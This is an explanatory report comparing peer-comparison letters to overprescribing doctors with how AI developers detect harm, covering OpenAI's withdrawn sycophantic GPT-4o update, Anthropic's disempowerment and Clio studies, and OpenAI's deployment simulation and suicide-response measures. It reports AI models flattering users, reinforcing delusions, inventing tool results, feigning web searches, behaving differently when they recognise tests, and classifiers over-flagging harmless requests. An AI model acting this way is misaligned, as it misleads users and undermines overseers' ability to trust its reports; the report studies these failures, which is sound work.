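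Like the opioid researchers, they did not measure patients' health. But nearly all of the reduction was in penicillins and macrolides, which doctors commonly prescribe for respiratory infections that often don't need them. Use of other antibiotics did not change significantly. This is an indirect sign that the letter reduced prescriptions of little value.

An Australian trial tested the effect of peer comparison separately from the rest of the letter. In June 2017, Australia's Chief Medical Officer wrote to general practitioners whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 30% for their region. *Nudge vs Superbugs* (2018), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, compared four versions of the letter with no letter among 6,649 doctors. One version contained only the usual education about antibiotic resistance, with two posters. Another added only a line comparing the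 doctor with others in the region, such as "You prescribe more antibiotics than 85 per cent of prescribers".

| What doctors received | Prescriptions filled per 1,000 consultations | Reduction compared with no letter |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 109.3 | – |
| Education | 105.8 | 3.2% |
| Education and peer comparison | 99.2 | 9.3% |
| Peer comparison and materials for delayed prescriptions | 97.9 | 10.4% |
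| Peer comparison with a graph, in a shorter letter | 95.8 | 12.3% |

Adding one line that compared prescribers with their peers nearly tripled the reduction, from 3.2% to 9.3%. Because the sender, the education and the timing were the same, this is the best evidence in these trials that a comparison with peers changes behavior. The letter with the graph produced an even larger reduction, but it was also shorter and contained less education, so the graph may not explain all of the difference.

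The trial can't show how much the Chief Medical Officer's name mattered, since it appeared on all four letters. The 3.2% reduction from the education letter could have come from the name, the education or the posters. To measure the sender's effect, researchers would need to send the same words under different names, which neither the English nor the Australian trial did.

The Australian letters described each doctor's own prescribing, while the English ones described the whole practice's. The Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government chose individual figures because a doctor given a practice-wide figure can assume that colleagues are responsible. The larger effect in Australia fits this explanation and the Cochrane finding that data on individuals are associated with larger effects. But the two countries also differ in their doctors, how much they prescribe and the wording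 of their letters.

The very highest prescribers responded most. In the month when they worked best, the comparison letters reduced prescribing by 16.0% among doctors between the 85th and 100th percentiles and by 11.7% among those between the 70th and 85th. In this trial, then, prescribing far more than their peers did not discourage doctors from trying to cut back. The effects weakened over time. The letter with the graph reduced prescriptions by 14.6% in its second month and 8.8% in its sixth.

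### Comparing doctors with the top performers

The English and Australian doctors learned how many of their peers prescribed less than they did. A trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2016 set a higher standard by comparing clinicians with top performers. It included 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and clinicians at some of them received monthly emails about their antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that don't call for antibiotics. The emails congratulated clinicians with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing on being top performers. They told the others "You are not a top performer," as quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, and gave their own rate and the typical rate of a top performer.

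Unnecessary prescribing fell from 19.9% of visits to 3.7% in practices that received these emails. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that received none of the interventions Meeker and colleagues tested, so the emails accounted for only about five of the 16 percentage points. The trial shows that the emails worked, but not that comparing prescribers with top performers works better than comparing them with the average, because no group received emails that used the average. The emails also repeated the message every month and linked to prescribing guidelines.

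A pilot of the same interventions shows how easy it is to misread such a fall. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians first completed an educational module, and then the researchers randomly assigned them to different combinations of peer comparison and two kinds of prompts. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but it didn't fall significantly more among clinicians who received peer comparison than among those who didn't. Most of the change could have come from the education, clinicians knowing they were in a study, or a general trend.

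The trial by Kiefe and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of comparing physicians with top performers. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) reports that all the physicians in the trial received a letter with their scores on several quality measures, and that some letters also compared those scores with the top performers'. Adding the comparison raised by 57% the odds that a patient received a flu vaccine. The other four scores also improved, two of them significantly.

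In Ontario, by contrast, showing physicians the lowest-prescribing quarter instead of the median did not noticeably change their prescribing, perhaps because few of them opened their reports. The stricter comparison did seem to affect what they thought of their colleagues. In questionnaires that 33 of the physicians returned to McCleary and colleagues, those shown the median tended to agree that colleagues in other homes were adjusting their prescribing appropriately, while those shown the lowest-prescribing quarter tended to be neutral. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they intended to change their own prescribing.

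### Two Medicare letter trials with opposite results

Official letters that compare prescribers with their peers do not always work. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, can identify unusually heavy prescribers from its data on the prescriptions it covers. In 2014 its administrators selected 1,525 who had prescribed far more Schedule II drugs than others in the same state and specialty, on average about five times as many prescriptions. Schedule II drugs are the legally prescribable drugs with the highest potential for abuse, including opioids such as oxycodone and stimulants such as Adderall.

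In a trial by Sacarny and colleagues, half of the selected prescribers received a letter with text and graphs showing how unusual their prescribing was. The researchers analyzed 1,518 prescribers after removing seven who had died before the selection. Over the next 90 days, prescribers in the control group accounted for an average of 461 prescriptions each. After adjustment for past prescribing, the letter group averaged 3.5 more (95% confidence interval from 6.4 fewer to 13.4 more). The interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.4%.

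Bad addresses can't explain why the reduction was so small. Of the 760 letters, 131 came back undelivered, and Medicare sent them again to corrected addresses over the following two months. Even if none of those 131 prescribers ever received the letter, a 1.4% reduction overall would mean a reduction of only about 1.7% among the rest (1.4 ÷ 0.83). If only half of the 760 prescribers read the letter, the reduction among those who read it would be about 2.8%. The Medicare trial is much stronger evidence of failure than the Ontario trial.

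The recipients may have been unusually hard to influence, because investigators had already looked into 21% of them for fraud or abuse. A letter can correct a doctor who doesn't realize their prescribing is abnormal, but someone who sells prescriptions already knows that. But the researchers also found no effect among recipients who hadn't been investigated before, so fraud is at best part of the explanation.

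They then redesigned the letters and tested them on quetiapine, an antipsychotic. Doctors often prescribe it to calm people with dementia, although antipsychotics can increase these patients' risk of falls, strokes and death. Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* that the letters substantially reduced quetiapine prescribing for at least two years. The two trials differed in many ways.

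| | Schedule II trial | Quetiapine trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Extreme outliers, including specialists and nurse practitioners | Primary care physicians in roughly the top 5% of quetiapine prescribers |
| Number in trial | 1,518 | 5,055 |
| Letters | One, in September 2014 | Three, in April, August and October 2015 |
| Message | Prescribing is far above that of peers | Prescribing is high compared with peers and under review by Medicare |
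| Control group | No letter | Letters about an unrelated regulation |
| Effect on prescribing | None detected in 90 days | Substantial reduction for at least two years |

Medicare sent both sets of letters, and both compared recipients with their peers, so the difference in results must come from something else, such as the drug, the recipients, the repeated mailings or the warning of a review. Sacarny and colleagues had deliberately changed several of these at once. They wanted prescribers to know that someone was monitoring them, and research on tax collection had found that messages about penalties worked better than messages about fairness. Changing several things at once is a sensible way to find a letter that works, but researchers then can't tell which change mattered.

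Each trial isolates the effect of its own letters fairly well. The quetiapine trial does so better because its control group also received letters from Medicare. If any letter from Medicare made doctors more careful, both groups would have changed, so the difference between them reflects the content and number of the warnings, not just contact from a powerful insurer.

### Did less quetiapine harm anyone?

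The quetiapine trial also produced more evidence than the others about how the letters affected patients. Harnisch and colleagues linked the prescribers to insurance claims and nursing home assessments for their patients with dementia, about 85,000 in nursing homes and 261,000 in the community. The letters reduced quetiapine use by 6.7% in nursing homes and by 14.8% in the community. The reduction in the community lasted through the end of 2018, more than three years after the final letter. Patients did not receive significantly more of other antipsychotics or sedatives instead.

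If patients had needed the drug to control their behavior, taking it away might have made them more agitated. In nursing homes, 18.6% of patients in the control group showed agitated or reactive behavior in a given quarter. The letters changed that figure by somewhere between a drop of 1.2 percentage points and a rise of 0.8. The researchers also found no significant worsening in thinking ability, depression, hospital stays or emergency visits. Among patients living in the community, the death rate per quarter was 0.1 percentage points lower in the letter group. That difference was just statistically significant, but it could easily have arisen by chance because the study tested so many outcomes.

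These results make widespread harm unlikely, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people, because most patients in the analysis had never taken quetiapine. Among patients living in the community, the letters lowered the share receiving the drug in a given quarter by 1.6 percentage points. If one in ten of the people who went without it had to go to the hospital as a result, hospital stays across all the patients would rise by only 0.16 points, well within the study's margin of error of 0.3 points. Any benefits would be just as hard to detect. Developers would face the same problem, and they don't have Medicare's records of what happened to people afterward.

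### A death and a rate carry different information

A letter about a death tells a clinician what happened to one person, while a letter about a rate tells them only how often they do something. The NIH summary of the San Diego trial presents the death letter as an advance on earlier letters about heavy prescribing, which it describes as ineffective. That description fits the letters in the Schedule II trial, but the English, Australian and quetiapine letters all worked.

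The 9.7% reduction in San Diego isn't directly comparable with the 9.3% reduction from the Australian letter that added a peer comparison to education. The letters concerned different drugs and came from different senders in different countries. The San Diego letter also went to any clinician who had a death among their patients, while the Australian letter went only to heavy prescribers. None of these trials randomly assigned some clinicians to hear about a death and others to see their prescribing rate, so they can't show which kind of feedback changes behavior more.

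The two kinds of letter differ more clearly in how well they identify the clinicians who need to change. In an invented example, 100 careful and 100 careless clinicians each prescribe opioids to 200 patients. Each patient's chance of a fatal overdose within a year is 1 in 2,000 with a careful clinician and twice that with a careless one. In a typical year, about 10 of the careful clinicians and 18 of the careless ones would have at least one patient die. If those clinicians were sent letters about the deaths, about a third of the recipients would be careful, and about 82 careless clinicians would receive nothing. Letters comparing prescribing rates could reach most of those 82 if their carelessness showed up as heavy prescribing.

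Rates can also mislead because a high rate may be appropriate for unusually sick patients, and a low rate may mean that some people are going without treatment. Hallsworth and colleagues excluded two practices that specialized in treating homeless people, along with practices whose rates were extreme enough to suggest an error or very different patients. A recipient who believes a comparison is unfair has a reason to ignore it. A patient's death is harder to dispute, although a clinician may reasonably deny responsibility for it.

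The argument about chance applies even more strongly to a large chatbot company. So many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT that some would die whatever the model wrote, so a single death can't show that a safety behavior is failing more often than it should. The conversation before the death may still reveal a fault that nobody had thought to count, as Lev's case revealed that she had not checked the patient's records.

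To send the letters, a medical examiner has to know who prescribed drugs to the person who died. California pharmacies must report every controlled drug they dispense to a state database each week, and staff in Los Angeles used it to find the prescribers. According to Doctor and colleagues, 49 of the 50 US states run a similar database. Medical examiners have no database of which chatbot a person had been talking to, so a company usually learns of a death only if a relative, the police, a lawyer or a journalist connects it to the chatbot.

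## User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers rarely hear about deaths, but they constantly receive user ratings. ChatGPT users, for example, can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days.

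OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

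OpenAI noticed a problem and began withdrawing the update in four days, while the San Diego letters took months to reach clinicians. But the company was reacting to what the model wrote and how users felt about it. Neither of its two public accounts describes what happened to anyone who took the model's advice.

### How ratings entered training

After a model's initial training on text, OpenAI trains it further on examples of ideal replies. OpenAI then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, an automated system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which might separately reflect whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

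The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some made-up scores show how this can happen. A user asks whether to quit a job to pursue a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives the candid reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.70. Raising approval's share above 40% is enough to favor the flattering reply, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model and users'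 tastes stay the same.

How much the ratings contributed in this case is less certain. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company has not described any comparison that isolates the ratings' effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, published a few days later, it presented the ratings as one likely cause among several.

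### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI's checks before the release included *offline evaluations*, in which the model answers fixed sets of prompts that test areas such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users.

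The company also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Four employees said they were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times.

An A/B test is normally a randomized trial, so OpenAI probably had good evidence of the update's effect on approval. But OpenAI had also trained the model on approval, so the test mostly confirmed that the training had worked and couldn't show that approval was the wrong goal.

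The best warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI asks experienced staff to try out each new version, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

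Both versions could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needed a better test if nobody had identified the problem, but a better test might not have helped if the team had identified it and managers went ahead anyway.

OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The Decoder, summarizing the Times's reporting, attributes the decision to management's wish to prioritize engagement. The figures on daily use don't show why people came back, since someone may return to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it praises them. In the feedback cycle that Brown and colleagues described, the testers' warning reached the right people but failed at the acceptance stage. A vague impression from a few experts was easy to discount beside measurements from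 many users.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates. It hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

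The commitment on blocking launches is probably the most important of these, because it changes which evidence people inside the company can use to win an argument. But it works only if the company is willing to delay a popular model, and outsiders can't easily check that.

OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it collected feedback. Feedback collected later would capture the regret someone feels a month after quitting a job on a chatbot's advice, but it would miss the harm to someone who comes to believe something false and stays happy with the chatbot that encouraged it.

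Withdrawing the update was a limited remedy, because it returned users to an earlier version that nobody had shown to be safe. According to The Decoder, that version also had sycophancy problems.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

A single failed update can't show whether users often approve of replies that leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call *disempowerment*. In this sense, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

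A person's true values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, that might be a severe distortion of reality. When the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

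To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Thumbs-up rate when there was potential | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
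| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The first three columns describe the December sample. The last two describe the rated sample, which contained some signs of distorted value judgments, and they include moderate as well as severe potential.

Severe cases were rare overall, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Users usually asked for this kind of help, such as who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a partner, and seldom objected to Claude's answer.

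The ratings support the idea that approval can rise while a user is worse off. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with such signs of regret had below-average ratings. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. More worryingly, people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, so a company relying on ratings would have counted these conversations as successes.

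This evidence has weaknesses. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. However, errors by the model doing the rating could push the counts up. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly found signs of distorted beliefs in one in every 2,100 harmless conversations, those errors could account for the whole figure.

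The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, or the rise may reflect a change in which conversations people rate. If newer models make fewer coding mistakes, fewer people will complain about code, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But because the mix of rated conversations can change, their total is a poor denominator for measuring trends.

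Developers usually train on more than raw ratings. Many use a *preference model*, which learns to predict which replies people would prefer and then scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so it didn't strongly reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

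Anthropic concluded that its safeguards, which mostly examine one exchange at a time, could miss patterns that build up over time. It suggested studying users across many conversations, interviewing them and running randomized trials.

### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

Better telemetry can still address part of the problem that occurred in April 2025. OpenAI had no measure of how often its new model flattered people. A company can estimate this from conversations without asking users whether they liked the replies.

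Privacy is one obstacle, since users don't expect employees to read their messages. Anthropic addresses this with Clio, the tool behind the disempowerment study. A Claude model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations.

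In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and recognizing that someone is asking about a relationship is easier than judging whether the advice distorted their view of it. But analyzing 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

Anthropic staff have also used Clio to find groups of near-identical requests from many accounts, none of which looked suspicious alone, and banned a network that was producing spam. They also used it to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. These had been flagging harmless requests about résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. For safety work like this, Anthropic drops some of the privacy steps, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results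 back to accounts.

This kind of analysis can make a safety behavior more accurate, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyzes only conversations, not what people do as a result. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it is also likely to miss a single disastrous one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clio analyzes conversations that have already taken place. OpenAI has developed a way to estimate how a model will behave before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called Deployment Simulation:

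1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast.
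5. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Ordinary safety tests often use difficult or artificial prompts, so they are a poor guide to how often a problem will occur in normal use. Models may also recognize them as tests and behave differently. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as tests nearly all of the ordinary tests, but only about 5% of the replayed conversations and about 5% of the real ones.

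Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. For prohibited content, such as hate or harassment, there were 13 cases in which a rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts.

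For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but some of its errors were large.

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
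|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The last two categories in the table come closest to what went wrong in April 2025, though none of the 20 is called sycophancy. In both, the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the actual rate went up. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence became about two and a half times as common.

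Williams and colleagues finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. They trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main one. Future forecasts may therefore be more accurate, but these give little reason yet to trust the method on emotional harms.

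The method also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages. It simulates only one reply, so it can miss dependence that builds up over weeks. No user reads the simulated replies, so they can't help or hurt anyone. The check after release covers replies that people did read, but it counts only what the model wrote.

Replies encouraging dependence rose by about 20 per 100,000, but telemetry can't show how many people those replies harmed. Randomized studies of flattering models have begun to measure such effects, and a developer could combine their results with rates from telemetry to estimate total harm.

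### Public conversations as a substitute for company data

Outside researchers usually can't run these analyses because companies keep users' conversations private. One alternative is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let others see anonymized transcripts.

Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for spotting large differences between models but not for deciding close cases. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst where people's use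 of AI has changed most since 2024, especially in technical work and tasks that models carry out with some independence.

Public data could still give developers a comparison they lack. Anyone can run several companies' models on the same conversations and see which one flatters people most, much as the letters to doctors compared each doctor with their peers. But Williams and colleagues have so far checked the method only against real use of OpenAI's models.

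Companies can also let outsiders study their data indirectly. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three research groups, including one at Stanford and one at Oxford, use Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to run their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The company could not veto findings for being inconvenient. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and saw only the combined results. They had practiced on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the transcripts. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude usually receives, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them.

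## How ChatGPT answers suicidal users, by company figures and outside tests

In October 2025, six months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published estimates of how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide and how well it answers them. Outside groups have since run their own tests, mostly with simulated users. Newer models seem to write safer replies to people who are openly suicidal, but neither OpenAI nor the outside groups measured what happened to users after the conversations.

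### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

The estimate depends on an automated system that looks for a few conversations among a great many, so even a low error rate can distort it. In a hypothetical example, 150 out of 100,000 users show signs of suicidal intent. The system catches 90% of them (135 people) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (about 100 people). More than 40% of the about 235 people flagged are then false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% instead, the total would rise to about 335, even though the same number of users showed signs of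 suicidal intent.

OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It gives no error rates in its announcement, but warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within a year showing whether its changes had made the harms it tracks less common. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because the share of users who mention suicide could rise if more suicidal people came to trust ChatGPT, or fall if they stopped confiding in it.

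### How OpenAI measured its October 2025 update

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on October 3. To prepare the update, it wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies and checked them with outside mental health experts. It then used the guides to train and grade the model. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

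The announcement and a technical supplement, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), contain several measures of how much replies about suicide and self-harm improved.

| What OpenAI tested | Who graded the replies | Earlier model | Acceptable replies | Fall in unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Not stated | GPT-5, August version | Not stated | 65% |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations, graded for desired behavior | Automated grader | GPT-5, August version | 77% to 91% | 61% |
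| Difficult prompts about self-harm intent, graded for banned content | Language model | GPT-5, August version | 87.4% to 93.3% | 47% |
| Difficult prompts about self-harm instructions, graded for banned content | Language model | GPT-5, August version | 80.5% to 89.0% | 44% |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | Not stated | 52% |

OpenAI measured the rise from 77% to 91% on conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. This is a sensible way to build a test, since models can't be compared on a test they all pass. But it means, as OpenAI points out, that the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails in normal use.

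The choice of conversations may also favor the new model. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on ten kinds of prompt, with none in common. On a test of only the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, even though they are equally safe. The August model passed 77% of OpenAI's test, so the test can't be that lopsided, but some of the improvement could be due to how the conversations were chosen.

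The 65% drop in substandard replies avoids this problem because it was measured in real conversations, but OpenAI didn't publish the rate before or after. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people gets one relevant reply per week. If 10% of replies used to fall short, 3.5% still do, or 42,000 a week. If the earlier rate was 1%, it is now 0.35%, or 4,200 a week. OpenAI was also introducing other safeguards at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the new model.

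The figure for real conversations presumably leaves out conversations that OpenAI's detection system missed, which may be the ones ChatGPT handles worst. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company's safeguards fail to block something, it is usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated graders, though they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, and coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of replies evens out random disagreements, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that most clinicians share, such as one about how well a particular kind of reply works.

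All five measures improved, so ChatGPT's replies very probably moved closer to OpenAI's policy. But OpenAI was mostly checking that the model had learned what it was trained to do, as it was in the A/B test of the flattering update. This time the training drew on clinical advice, which is a much better basis than users' approval.

### Risk that builds up over time

People don't always reveal that they are suicidal in one message. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit of 810 simulated conversations in which chatbots' behavior became more concerning as the conversations went on. Someone might also hint at suicide in one conversation and, the next day, start another with a question that would seem harmless if the model had no record of the first.

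OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

The published results all come from OpenAI's internal tests. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. When the signs of danger were spread across separate conversations, it improved by 39% in GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

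These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. An improvement of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, or that unsafe replies fell from 10% to 5%. In October, OpenAI had already estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so either the May tests used harder conversations or the 50% is a fall in unsafe replies.

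OpenAI also tested the notes, which scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them. This is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence of how the notes affect people who were in crisis a few weeks ago and now have an innocent question about their medication. An inaccurate or outdated note could lead ChatGPT to refuse them an answer they need.

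### Alerting a friend

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Platformer in October 2025 that the company was also exploring easier ways to reach an emergency contact. Seven months later, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts someone the user has chosen.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
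2. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message contains no details of the conversation.

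This is less drastic than calling the police. OpenAI may report threats against other people to the police, but in August 2025 it said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

The announcement gives no results, and as of NPR's report OpenAI had said only that adoption was good. OpenAI could publish how many contacts accept, how many alerts the automated system proposes, how many of those the reviewers approve and how long they take, all without revealing anything private. It could also ask contacts whether they reached the user and whether the user needed help, and so learn what happened after the conversation, which it rarely can.

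They still wouldn't show what difference the alerts make. People who name a contact have at least one person they trust, so they might do better than other users even without the feature. To account for this, OpenAI could randomly choose which adults ChatGPT invites to set it up, and compare everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't. Anyone could still turn the feature on in the settings. The comparison would need a great many people, because most of those invited would probably ignore the invitation.

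### Transluce's simulated users

All of these figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations of its product. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much broader outside test. It covered 77 variants of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026.

Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. These simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, and automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. According to Transluce, seven of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

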